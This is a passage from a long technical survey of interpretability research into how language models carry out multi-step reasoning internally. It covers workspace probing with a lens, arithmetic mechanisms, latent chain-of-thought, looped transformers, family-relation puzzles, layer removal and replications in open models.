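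To check that the model uses the numbers at these depths, the researchers averaged its activity over many prompts in which the parentheses came to 21, and separately over prompts in which they came to another value. They added the difference between the averages to the residual stream at one layer at a time. If the other value is 30, for example, the answer should change to 67. The patch worked around layer 71 and had no effect earlier or later. The lack of a later effect makes sense, because changing the 21 can't alter the answer once the model has doubled it. The equivalent patch for 42 worked around layer 79, and the one for 49 worked only in the last few layers.

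Swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that each number is used in a different calculation. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favor 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favor 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. These swaps worked even though all the earlier swaps of number words had failed.

But the model didn't follow the written steps exactly. The lens showed "doubled" as a separate concept, and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7). The 2 never appeared separately, so the model seems to have merged "times" and "2" into a single operation before applying it.

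The result of the first addition was readable, but swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number had almost no effect on the answer. The researchers conclude that the model adds these two numbers outside the workspace and then uses the result inside it. However, they made the swaps only in the upper half of the layers, so the model could have finished using the 4 and the 17 before those layers.

### Calculating while thinking of something else

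Claude can also calculate silently while writing about something unrelated. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence about the crooked painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". They then gave the model two silent tasks at once and recorded how often words for both tasks appeared in the lens's top ten at the same token.

| Silent tasks | How often the second appeared where the first did | Expected if the tasks ignored each other |
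|---|---|---|
| Think about citrus fruits and about farm animals | 46% | 53% |
| Think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2 | 9% | 29% |

Two concepts shared tokens about as often as expected, but a concept and a calculation rarely did. In one example, fruit words appeared at "ook" in "crookedly" and the calculation's answer appeared at "on". Doing both tasks mainly affected the calculation. Its answer reached the lens's top five somewhere in the response in 95% of trials when it was the only silent task, and in 72% when the model also had to think about a concept.

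This suggests a test for whether a task uses the workspace that doesn't require knowing which concept to swap. A calculation that ran entirely outside the workspace should be no less likely to occur at tokens where the model is representing fruit. However, part of the effect may come from the measure, because a calculation brings in words such as "answer" and "equals" along with its numbers, and these can push fruit words out of a list of ten.

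### Adding without carrying

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used parallel routes. One worked with approximate values and produced a sum of about 92. Another used only the last digits, where a feature for 6 plus 9 promoted answers ending in 5. Children usually learn to do this in sequence: they add the 6 and the 9, write down 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

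These two partial results together determine the answer. The nearest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 85 and 95, which are 7 and 3 away, so the answer must be 95. In general, the last digit leaves candidates 10 apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to choose between them. The model doesn't need to carry the 1 because the estimate already accounts for it.

Anthropic's researchers later used the J-lens to examine a feature that is active when a sum ends in 95. The feature responds to evidence that the sum ends in 5 and to evidence that its last two digits are close to 95. When both are present, it promotes 95 and suppresses competing answers. Features like this one combine the approximate route and the last-digit route.

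This still counts as integration, because the model forms partial results and combines them later, even though they aren't the ones people learn to write down. A researcher who looked for the carried 1 and didn't find it might wrongly conclude that the model had memorized the sum.

Models can also find the last digit geometrically. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and proposed that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm. A dial with ten marks, numbered 0 to 9, illustrates the idea. To find the last digit of 36 + 59, the hand starts at 0 and moves 6 marks, then 9 more. It makes one full turn and stops at 5. The dial doesn't record the full turn, which corresponds to the carried 1.

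Researchers disagree about how general these mechanisms are. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts accounts in which models run an algorithm with those in which they use a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each help with some sums. Claude's method has elements of both. It combines an estimate with a last digit, which works for any two numbers, but some of the features involved respond only when both numbers fall within particular ranges.

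Testing models on longer numbers should help distinguish the two accounts, because a general algorithm should also work on them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) found that accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers even after models' internal representations of numbers improved. But the paper also notes that longer numbers test two abilities at once, since a model has to represent the numbers before it can add them.

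A model may also take more steps than it needs. The months repeat every twelve, so it could find the month six months after August by moving halfway around a circle of months. According to *a geometric calculator*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, Llama 3.1 8B instead converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in one forward pass. Goodfire describes this as an efficient reuse of existing machinery. A longer route can be easier to learn if the model can already do each step.

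### Long chains in which only the last steps are visible

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied much longer calculations in a small model that reasons with latent chain of thought. Such a model produces a series of vectors, called latent thoughts, before it answers. These give it extra computation without written steps that people could read. The main model had three layers and six latent thoughts, and it learned partly by imitating a version of itself that wrote down every step.

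The model received a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and had to keep updating a value s:

s₁ = x₁

s_t = s_{t−1} × x_t + 1 (mod 50)

Here "mod 50" means the remainder after dividing by 50. With inputs 6, 9 and 3, the value starts at 6, then becomes 55, which reduces to 5, and finally becomes 16.

On two-hop chains like this one, the model did form the intermediate value, 5, which was readable in the latent thoughts. The final input, 3, was not readable there. Attention carried it directly to the position where the model answers, and the model combined the two numbers at that position.

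Patching supports this account. The researchers changed one input so that the model answered incorrectly, then copied activity from the correct run into one location at a time:

- **After a change to the second input**, restoring the activity at the marker just before the latent thoughts recovered every answer. Restoring the first latent thought recovered about 80%.
- **After a change to the final input**, restoring any of the latent thoughts recovered no answers, but restoring the answer position recovered all of them.

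The intermediate value was readable in all six latent thoughts, but the model didn't depend on them equally. When the researchers replaced the activity in the fifth thought with activity from a problem with a different intermediate value, the answer changed to match in only 0.5% of cases. The model still answered 47% of the problems correctly when they blocked the answer position from reading the other five thoughts and the markers before and after the latent thoughts. The fifth thought therefore contains a usable copy of the value, and replacing it has little effect because the model can rely on earlier copies.

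With three hops, both intermediate values usually appeared. On chains of four to 31 hops, the lens and the probes reliably found only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two. The final input still went directly to the answer position, and patching the latent thoughts couldn't recover the answer when that input was changed. When an earlier input was changed, patching generally recovered more answers the closer that input was to the end of the chain. Giving the model up to 20 latent thoughts didn't reliably make more steps appear.

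Liang and Pan trace this to the arithmetic, which makes much of a long chain irrelevant. Suppose one of the inputs is 10. The value after that step must be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, whatever it was before. If the next input is 5, all five become 6, and nothing earlier in the chain can affect the answer. With random inputs, the answer depends on average on only the last ten or so, so a model can usually ignore most of a 31-hop chain.

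With a prime modulus, no input erases anything, and the model has to keep track of the whole chain. The late intermediate value then stopped being readable, and accuracy fell sharply. These figures cover chains of up to 32 inputs:

| Modulus | Factors | Accuracy with latent thoughts | Accuracy with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Prime | 9% | 100% |
| 46 | 2 × 23 | 17% | 94% |
| 50 | 2 × 5 × 5 | 44% | 100% |
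| 48 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 | 91% | 100% |

The model does well when the task erases most of the history quickly, as it does with 48. With 46, about half of the possible inputs erase some information, but nearly all of these erase only whether the value was odd or even. Only an input of 23 erases the rest. The result for 46 therefore shows that the difference isn't simply between prime and composite numbers.

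The model was right less than half the time with a modulus of 50, so its success on some long chains isn't evidence of 31-hop reasoning. Writing out the steps solved the problem at all four moduli. Written steps similarly made Claude's answers to school math problems more robust when researchers removed its workspace.

The same pattern appeared without arithmetic. Liang and Pan gave the model lookup tables that map each of 50 states to another. On long chains, the last intermediate state was readable when some tables mapped several states to the same one, but not when every table kept all the states distinct.

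### The 80-hop chains

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, on chains of invented facts. Each question gave a starting entity and a list of relations. An everyday equivalent would give a person followed by "mother", "employer" and "city", and the model would have to name the city where the person's mother's employer is based.

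In an early version of the experiment, models trained on chains of up to 40 hops also did well on chains of 80. One of them ran its four layers four times during training, which gave it 16 layers in sequence. Following a 40-hop chain one step at a time would have required more than two hops per layer.

The researchers used patching to find out how the models did this. They ran a model on a 60-hop question and on a random question of the same length. They then replaced activity in the first run with activity from the second, one position and one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer changed. The largest effects were concentrated in the last few relations, which alone often determined the answer. A model that followed the whole chain should also have been sensitive to the early relations.

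Questions about ordinary facts can allow the same shortcut. Suppose a chain ends with "country of birth" and then "continent", and nearly everyone in the data was born in France or Germany. A model can answer "Europe" without identifying the person in the question.

Kohli and colleagues rebuilt the data to remove this shortcut. They used 200 entities and 10 relations, and made each relation a permutation, so that it never led from two entities to the same one. Knowing every relation in a chain but not its starting entity then leaves 200 possible answers, so reading only the end of the list no longer helps.

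The models could still learn chains from the new data, but only much shorter ones. The researchers added longer chains to the training only after a model reached 95% accuracy on the current length. A model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops. It did poorly on longer chains with the same number of loops, but with extra loops during testing it reached 24 hops. A model trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops and reached 17 with extra loops.

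With extra loops, the model's preference for the correct answer rose to a peak and then declined, which the researchers call overthinking. The peak was lower for longer chains, which left less room for error.

A model that has to use every relation might not identify every entity along the way. It could merge neighboring relations before applying them, much as Claude merged "times" and "2" into "doubled". But the eight-loop model had 32 sequential layers for 16 hops, and the six-loop model had 24 for 13. The models needed about two layers per hop, as one would expect if they mostly worked through the chain one step at a time.

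### When the data allow a shorter rule

If the data allow a shorter rule, a model doesn't have to compose intermediate results, and it may need far fewer hops to answer a question than someone used to construct it. Researchers can partly check for such a rule before they look inside the model, by measuring how accurately the last few inputs alone predict the answer. If the accuracy is high, success on long chains is weak evidence that the model took all the steps.

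Even when answering new questions requires composition, a model can start by memorizing the answers to its training questions. Kohli and colleagues observed this in a separate experiment with two-hop questions. Early in training, a looped model answered its training questions correctly although the bridge, the answer to the first hop, wasn't reliably readable. With much more training, the bridge appeared and the model began to answer new questions made from facts it had seen in other combinations.

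The last skill the model learned was combining facts it had seen only separately. A version with four loops needed about 10,000 passes through the training data to learn this, compared with about 100 to memorize the training questions. An ordinary eight-layer model never learned it. For these facts, that model computed the intermediate result only around layer 7, too late to look up the second fact, a problem that looping avoids.

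## Family-relation puzzles: do harder problems use more layers?

The looped models that learned chains of invented facts needed about two layers for each hop. If ordinary language models also work through a chain one step at a time, they should finish a two-hop question several layers before a ten-hop one. In April 2026, Curth and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested this on open models with about 120 million to 14 billion parameters.

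The puzzles come from CLUTRR, a generator that Sinha and colleagues built in 2019. It creates a family tree of three generations and describes a path through it, with one relation per sentence. In one five-hop story, Kenneth's wife is Stella, Stella's son is Gregory, Gregory's son is Jim, Jim's brother is Adrian, and Adrian's brother is Juan. The story ends with "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", and the model should continue with "grandson".

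The researchers generated 100 stories for each length from two to ten hops. The stories contain no irrelevant sentences. Each of the 14 possible answers is a single token, so the model has to compute the answer in one forward pass.

Some stories take fewer steps to solve than their hop count suggests. In one five-hop story, Jim is already Kenneth's grandson, and moving from Jim to two of his brothers doesn't change the relation. A model that ignores brothers could answer in three steps.

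### Two measurements on one story

In a shorter story, Tom has a brother called Sam, Sam has a brother called Leo, and Leo has a brother called Max. The prompt ends with "Therefore, Max is Tom's", and the answer is "brother".

The first measurement applies the logit lens to the last position at every layer. In the early layers, the top word is probably unrelated to families. In later layers, family words become more probable, and "brother" may eventually rank first. The researchers recorded the total probability of the 14 family words at each layer and whether the correct one ranked first.

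The second measurement uses patching to follow one relation through the model. Suppose the second sentence now makes Leo Sam's father instead of his brother, so that Max becomes Tom's uncle. The researchers run both versions, copy the activity at one layer and position from the original into the changed version, and check how far the prediction moves back toward "brother". Let D be the model's score for "brother" minus its score for "uncle", before softmax. Then

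recovery score = (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed)

and negative values count as zero. If D is 4 in the original story, −2 in the changed one and 1 after the patch, the recovery score is 3/6, or 0.5.

Patching the changed word's position before the first layer fully restores the original answer, because no other position has information about the word yet. The score at that position falls as later positions pick up the information. The score at the last position starts near zero and reaches 1 once that position contains everything the model will use about the word. In layers where both scores are low, other positions hold the information. The more such layers there are, the more of its depth the model uses to combine relations across the story.

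The researchers patched up to 30 stories per setting and kept only those where changing the relation changed the model's top answer. They didn't require either answer to be right, so the recovery score shows when a model combines relations but not whether it combines them correctly.

### Longer stories start earlier

In every model, family words became very likely about two-thirds of the way through the layers. This happened earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models. Because these models have similar architectures, Curth and colleagues suggest that differences in training determine how early the residual stream takes a form that the unembedding can decode. An answer that becomes decodable only in later layers may therefore have existed in another form in earlier ones.

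On other tasks, the answer becomes readable in later layers. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that the probability of the final answer often rises sharply near the last layers. Removing the answer's direction from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model changed whether it was correct in up to 55% of cases on one test, with the largest effect in late layers. The paper doesn't propose this pattern as a rule for all tasks.

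Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B behaved roughly as the popular summary predicts. Their accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on short stories than on long ones. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer regardless of story length. But the smaller models performed poorly overall, so they may not have been working through the relations at all.

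Accuracy could also explain part of the difference in the larger models, because the curves include stories that the model gets wrong. If a model rarely solves ten-hop stories, its curve for those stories stays low, and it is harder to see where the curve starts to rise. Comparing only correctly answered stories would help rule this out.

In the patching results, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer in longer stories, and on average it also began to reach the last position earlier. The models therefore seem to handle longer chains partly by starting sooner, which doesn't fit a simple picture in which harder problems finish later. Among stories with a wider mix of relations, information again left the changed word earlier in the longer ones, but it didn't begin to reach the last position earlier.

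Stories with more relations also contain more text, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. Adding irrelevant sentences to two-hop stories would show whether length alone changes the starting point.

Phi-4-Reasoning shows that an answer can be read out early and still change in later layers. On ten-hop stories, its accuracy reached up to 50% in the middle layers, then fell to 10% at the final layer, where the top token was often a row of underscores, like a blank to fill in. The researchers think this may partly reflect the model's later training on a chat format, which they didn't use in their tests. Grading only the output would greatly underestimate how often the correct answer could be read from the middle layers. The probability of family words also dipped in the final layers of almost every other model, so the last layers do more than refine an existing answer.

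### Training on the puzzles strengthens the effect

The researchers then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. They replaced the names with labels such as "Person1" so that the models couldn't memorize who was related to whom. They used both LoRA, which made small adjustments to the attention blocks only, and full fine-tuning, which changed every weight.

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
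|---|---|---|
| Does the answer become readable earlier in easier stories? | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Does the model use more layers to combine relations in longer stories? | Yes | Yes, and it uses more layers overall |
| Accuracy on stories longer than those in training | Holds up | Falls |
| Ability to predict ordinary text | Mostly intact | Lost |

In the LoRA models, the logit lens showed that answers became readable at similar depths for every story length. Only patching showed that the models mixed relations over a wider range of layers when the chain was longer.

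Full fine-tuning made the effect clearest but also destroyed the model's general language ability. GPT-2 Large's perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) was 15.6 before fine-tuning, 15.7 after LoRA, and over 1,000 after full fine-tuning. A general-purpose model may have fewer layers to spare for a hard puzzle because it also needs them for ordinary text, for example to assemble word pieces into words in the early layers. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models failed on longer stories because they had already learned to use all their layers on stories of the lengths they trained on.

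The trained models also generally attended less to brothers and sisters than to parents and uncles, which makes sense because adding a sibling to a chain often leaves the answer unchanged. So the amount of processing depends on which relations a story contains as well as how many.

### Why earlier studies found no effect

Csordás and colleagues looked for the same effect with a depth score. For each layer, they measured how much skipping it at earlier tokens changes the model's computation at later ones. If e₁ is this effect for the first layer and e_L for the last, the score is

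d = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + L·e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)

A higher score means later layers matter more. The analysis used 20 examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of math problems, and 20 for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

The score is an average position, so it can't detect a model that starts earlier and finishes later. Suppose a four-layer model uses only its two middle layers on an easy question, with effects of 0, 5, 5 and 0, and uses all four equally on a hard one. The score is 2.5 both times, although the model used twice as many layers on the hard question. Curth's fine-tuned models used a wider range of layers in much this way when the stories got longer.

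In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025), three other measures led to the same conclusion as the depth score. One finds the layer where new contributions stop canceling what is in the residual stream and start reinforcing it. The other two find where the logit lens comes close to the final prediction. These are the results of the first measure for four Qwen2.5 models, as a share of total depth:

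| Model size | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | GSM8K (school math) | AIME 2024 (competition math) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 61% | 75% | 71% |
| 7B | 64% | 75% | 68% |
| 14B | 58% | 69% | 65% |
| 32B | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The change came somewhat later on school math than on HellaSwag, but no later on competition math than on school math. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. In a 1.5B reasoning model, by one of the logit-lens measures, the change came at 75% of depth on HellaSwag, 7% on GSM8K and 89% on AIME.

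These figures average over all the tokens in an answer, which could hide a real effect. A written solution contains many tokens, such as those in "so there are", that need little computation however hard the problem is. If 5 tokens in a 100-token solution each needed ten extra layers, the average would rise by only half a layer.

A competition problem may also be harder than a school problem only because it takes more written steps, each no more demanding than a line of school math. In that case, even a perfect measure would show the same depth per token for both. This would fit another of Hu's results, that models trained to write long chains of thought didn't use more of their depth than the models they came from. In Curth's experiments, the model answers in a single token, so it can't spread the work across written steps.

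The choice of measure also matters, so averaging can't explain everything. When Curth and colleagues applied two of the older measures to the family stories, the results for models without fine-tuning were mixed. In the middle and later layers, contributions to the residual stream were sometimes slightly larger for longer stories, but only when averaged over the whole prompt, not at the last token.

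Some of the opposing evidence doesn't involve averages. Csordás and colleagues erased the activity at individual tokens of an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, one layer at a time. Every token mattered until about the middle of the model, and the terms needed for later steps stopped mattering no later than the others. If the model had worked through the problem in order, its answer should have depended on those terms until later layers.

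Small models trained from scratch on math problems used more depth for later steps, but fine-tuning a Llama model mostly failed to produce this pattern. Ordinary pretraining may therefore make a model less likely to spread steps over its layers, even when its architecture allows it.

A patching study by Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, also found no shift. They gave Llama models short records such as "color: indigo, animal: camel". The one-hop task was to return a field's value, and the two-hop task was to return the first letter of that value. The researchers replaced the activity at the field's name with activity from a prompt that asked for the other field. This changed the answer only up to a certain layer, which was about the same for both tasks. The test shows only when the model has finished reading the field's name, so the second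 hop could still have taken extra layers afterward.

### What breaks when researchers remove layers

Much of the early support for the popular summary came from experiments that removed layers. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, 2024) removed blocks of layers that barely changed the residual stream, then briefly retrained the models to compensate. They could remove roughly half of Llama-2-70B's layers before its performance on MMLU collapsed, compared with about 35% for Mistral 7B and 20% for the Qwen models. Removing any layers harmed performance on GSM8K and HellaSwag. The researchers concluded that shallow layers probably store knowledge while deep layers matter for reasoning.

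*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) may explain the abrupt collapse. It describes a transition at which a model begins to favor the correct answer. The pruning method first removes layers after this transition, which does little damage. Once it also removes early-to-middle layers, the model has too little depth left to reach the transition.

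Later work confirms that removing layers hurts math most, along with code. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen3-8B's MMLU score declined gradually as layers were removed, while its AIME 2024 score fell to nearly zero after the loss of a tenth of the layers. Models with missing layers often got stuck repeating a correct deduction or expressing doubt about the same step. Training on 10,000 worked solutions didn't restore the lost ability.

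Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers and found that performance dropped sharply in math and coding but little in summarization. They also removed a quarter of the layers from three models and retrained all the remaining weights on school math problems. Llama scored 79.3% before the removal, 0.9% after it, and 51.5% after retraining. Qwen's corresponding scores were 89.4%, 2.1%, and 65.2%.

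Math seems to depend on particular layers at many depths, so these losses don't show that it depends specifically on the deepest ones. Song and colleagues found that the layers whose removal most hurt Qwen3-8B's performance on GSM8K included 6 (near the start), 23 (past the middle) and 35 (at the very end). The sensitive layers also differ between model families. Perhaps each performs computations that the other layers can't replace. Long solutions make the damage worse because errors accumulate.

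The same task can also look deep or shallow depending on the method. Gromov's team found that removing any layers harmed performance on HellaSwag, whereas Song and colleagues removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and found that only the early ones mattered for this task.

Early exit applies the same idea to each question separately. The model stops before the last layer if its answer already seems settled, which saves computation on easy questions. It might even have helped Phi-4-Reasoning on the ten-hop stories, if the system had stopped at the right layer.

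*LEV* (2026) describes a looped model that can choose how many steps to take. With four steps instead of one, it solved a net 10 more of 72 standard questions (14%) and 19 more of 111 hard ones (17%). It gained little on easy questions because it already solved nearly all of them in one step. Extra steps added 19 percentage points on language understanding but nothing on two tests of taste. The need for depth thus depends on the kind of task as well as its difficulty, and extra steps probably help more with combining facts than with judging what people like.

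### Combining words into meanings

A task that people find easy can still rely on much of a model's depth. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, tested eight models on finding the word that fits a definition and on naming synonyms and broader categories. At a chosen layer, they merged the vectors for the tokens in a phrase, such as "old", "wooden" and "house", into one. If the model had already combined the words, merging their vectors should have done little harm to its performance.

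Performance dropped substantially when the researchers merged vectors, particularly in the early and middle layers. Larger models were more sensitive to merging. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models combine word meanings gradually across their layers rather than in a few specific ones. Some of the drop may instead occur because a merged vector is unlike the input that later layers normally receive.

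Abstract patterns seem to be concentrated in fewer layers. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern with different words. They trained a probe to recognize patterns in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. The probe worked best in the middle layers, where the identity of the words was harder to recover. This is compatible with a model combining words over many layers, because it may still represent the relations between them most abstractly in the middle.

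### Few layers or no workspace

The number of layers a task needs doesn't show whether it bypasses the workspace. The workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5 begins about 38% of the way through the model, so an answer that settles 60% of the way through may well have used it. Naming a country's capital takes one step but can use the workspace, while line breaking takes several steps and seems to bypass it.

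Some tasks respond very differently to the two kinds of removal:

| Task | Removing workspace content from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Removing layers from open models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Little effect | Gradual decline at first |
| Summarization | Large drop | Mostly stable when one layer is missing |
| GSM8K with written steps | Much less harm than to direct answers | Sharp drops at certain layers |

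The comparison is rough because the models and the strength of the interventions differ. A plausible explanation for the contrast is that workspace content persists over many layers, so a model can still summarize after losing one layer, but not after that content is removed from a whole band of layers. Arithmetic may instead need a particular layer's computation, even when the intermediate results are written out in the text.

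Researchers could use family stories to measure both properties on the same items. They would need a J-lens for an open model that solves the stories reliably. For each story the model answers correctly, they would record the layer at which the answer reaches first place in the logit lens and stays there, and the range of layers in which both recovery scores are low.

They would then swap an intermediate relation in the workspace. Suppose Anna's mother is Beth, Beth's brother is Carl, and Carl's father is Dan. The model may represent Carl as Anna's uncle before concluding that Dan is Anna's grandfather. If so, replacing "uncle" with "nephew" should change the answer to "brother", since a nephew's father is usually a brother.

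The swap has to happen before the answer is settled, or it would fail to change the answer even if the model had used the workspace. The model could also combine the relations in a different order, first working out that Dan is Beth's father, and never represent "uncle". Researchers should therefore also remove the strongest workspace content, whatever it is, and compare the result with an equally large random removal.

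The most informative comparison would be between stories of the same length whose answers settle at different layers. If the model reaches early answers without using its workspace, both interventions should affect them much less than late ones. If the interventions affect early and late answers equally, the layer at which an answer settles does not indicate whether the model used its workspace to reach it.

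## Repeating the tests in open models, and the critics

Testing family stories this way would require an open model in which workspace swaps work. Most of the evidence for a workspace comes from Claude, whose weights aren't public, so it matters whether other researchers get the same results in other models. Trying takes fairly little compute. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a lens averaged over 10 passages is almost as good as one averaged over 1,000. Nanda's team built an apparently usable lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight GPUs.

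### Two-step questions in five small models

In July 2026, an independent researcher tested five small models using a desktop computer and free cloud sessions. Two were versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and three were Qwen3 models from 2025, including a base model, which has had no training beyond pretraining. The researcher fitted a separate J-lens to each model with Anthropic's published code, and set the criteria for success before collecting most of the data.

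| | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 355M | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to 90 two-step questions | 7 | 15 | 8 | 28 | 37 |
| Bridge readable in the middle layers | 5 of 7 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 26 of 37 |
| Swap succeeded, counting only the top answer | 0 of 7 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 18 of 37 |
| Swap succeeded, counting the top five answers | 0 of 7 | 0 of 15 | 6 of 8 | 20 of 28 | 27 of 37 |

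Swapping the bridge changed the top answer in 38% to 49% of cases in the three Qwen3 models, and in none of 22 cases in GPT-2. With so few cases, GPT-2's true rate could be as high as about 15%, which is still well below the Qwen3 models' combined rate of 44%.

The failures in GPT-2 make the successes in Qwen3 more convincing. If swaps had worked in every model, they might show only that pushing any model toward "ant" makes ant-related answers more likely. The failures also show that a bridge can be readable in a language model without affecting its answer. Someone who only read GPT-2's middle layers would find the bridge for 13 of its 22 correct answers and might conclude that the model had reasoned in two steps.

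GPT-2 may have answered by a direct route. It got only 8% to 17% of the questions right, and those probably include some answers that were right by chance and some that it linked directly to the wording. "Spider" might then be readable only because the question mentions webs. But GPT-2 could also have used the bridge and still failed the test because it hadn't learned the relevant fact about the replacement. Testing it on one-step questions about each replacement would help distinguish these explanations.

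The lens may also fit GPT-2 badly. In the Qwen3 models, the lens's top directions accounted for about twice as much of the variation in activity as expected by chance, while in GPT-2 they accounted for no more than expected by chance. The researcher takes this as a second sign that GPT-2 has no workspace, but a lens that had found the wrong directions would produce the same result.

Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the larger GPT-2 answered more questions correctly than Qwen3 0.6B and still didn't respond to swaps. Post-training doesn't explain it, because swaps also worked in the base model. The base model's 49% to 39% lead over its post-trained version could easily be chance. The researcher suspects modern pretraining is the cause, but the two model families also differ in training data, architecture and tokenizer. The study is one person's work, with only 7 to 37 usable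 questions per model and no question that all five models answered correctly.

Claude's ability to report its workspace content hardly appeared in the Qwen3 models. On 14 prompts testing for it, each model gave at most one valid answer that was readable in its middle layers beforehand. The Qwen3 models therefore seem to use this content for reasoning without being able to report it, whereas Claude can do both.

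### A 27-billion-parameter model

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated more of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens built from 25 passages. They consider the core claims replicated, but the results were uneven:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports by swapping concepts | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
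| Reading and swapping English words during tasks in other languages | Worked |
| Two-step factual questions | Bridge swaps had a weak effect, and answer swaps worked better |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |
| Grouping of layers | Four or five bands, less distinct than Claude's three |

The two-step result raises a problem for swap experiments in general. Suppose a model represents a country and its capital with a shared component. Let f stand for "French", c for "Chinese", n for "is a country" and k for "is a capital":

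France = f + n, Paris = f + k

China = c + n, Beijing = c + k

Replacing France with China adds c − f to the activity. If the model has already computed "Paris", the result is

(f + k) + (c − f) = c + k = Beijing

The answer changes correctly although the model never looked up China's capital. Replacing Paris with Beijing also adds c − f, so on this account the two swaps should work about equally well. In Claude, bridge swaps worked much better than answer swaps in the layers where the model was probably between the two steps, which is good evidence against this explanation. In some of Nanda's Qwen prompts, the two swaps did work about equally well. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs like France and Paris. The study of small models tested only bridge swaps, so some of its successes could have the same cause.

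Nanda found the rhyme and arithmetic results among the most persuasive in Claude, so the failure to reproduce them in Qwen matters. Nanda says the failure could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen's weaker abilities. For now, there is stronger evidence that the lens finds meaningful content in an open model than that the model works through intermediate results in order.

### Do the same tasks bypass the workspace?

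Most of these experiments test whether a model uses its workspace. Showing that a task bypasses the workspace also requires evidence that changing the workspace leaves the task unaffected. The Spanish-to-French swap did not affect how Claude continued a passage, but it did affect Gemma-2-9b in *JLence*'s test, so the same task may be automatic in one model and not in another.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, came closer to repeating the selectivity tests, using models that process both images and text. They found that the question affects which concepts are readable across several model families and sizes. In a similar experiment, "adjective" appeared in Claude's workspace only when someone asked for the part of speech. Huang and Wang also found that swapping concepts affected several tasks. These results support selective access and flexible use, but neither identifies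 a task that models can solve without the workspace.

Their work also suggests that a swap can fail because it replaces too little of a concept. When Qwen3-VL-8B saw a Canadian flag, the readout contained "Canada", "Canadian" and the Chinese word for Canada. "Maple" ranked 116th, but it was among the five words that contributed most when the researchers reconstructed the activity from lens vectors. A swap that replaces only "Canada" leaves much of the concept in place.

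Huang and Wang therefore replaced a whole set of directions at once. Let P be the projection onto the directions for both concepts, such as Canada and Australia. The new activity is

h_new = (I − P) h_Canada + P h_Australia

where I is the identity matrix, and the two h's come from runs with the two flags. The first term keeps everything about the Canadian run outside those directions, and the second supplies the Australian content within them. If the question asks for the country's capital, a successful replacement changes "Ottawa" to "Canberra". The effects generally became stronger as the sets grew. A task that seems automatic when researchers swap one word might therefore change if they swapped twenty.

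*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found a similar problem with ablation. Removing the direction for the concept queried in a prompt left 72% of correct answers intact in an ordinary Qwen model, and 71% and 61% in the looped models Ouro and Huginn. Removing an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer. The answers that survived may still have used the workspace. In a looped model, the next loop could reconstruct a single missing direction, but it couldn't restore the wider workspace content when the researchers removed ten.

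The same ablation can also have different effects in different models. When the researchers removed the answer's own direction, Qwen kept 53% of its correct answers, Ouro 19% and Huginn none. They attribute this to how closely each model's internal states resemble output words. A lower score after ablation may therefore reflect the format of a model's internal states rather than how much the model relies on its workspace.

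### Evidence that doesn't use the lens

All of these tests look for words, whereas *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) looks for integration by measuring how parts of a model share information. It distinguishes redundancy, where two sources contain the same information, from synergy, where information is available only from both sources together.

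Consider a secret bit Z that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. To encrypt it, someone flips a coin, N, and records 1 if Z and N differ and 0 if they match:

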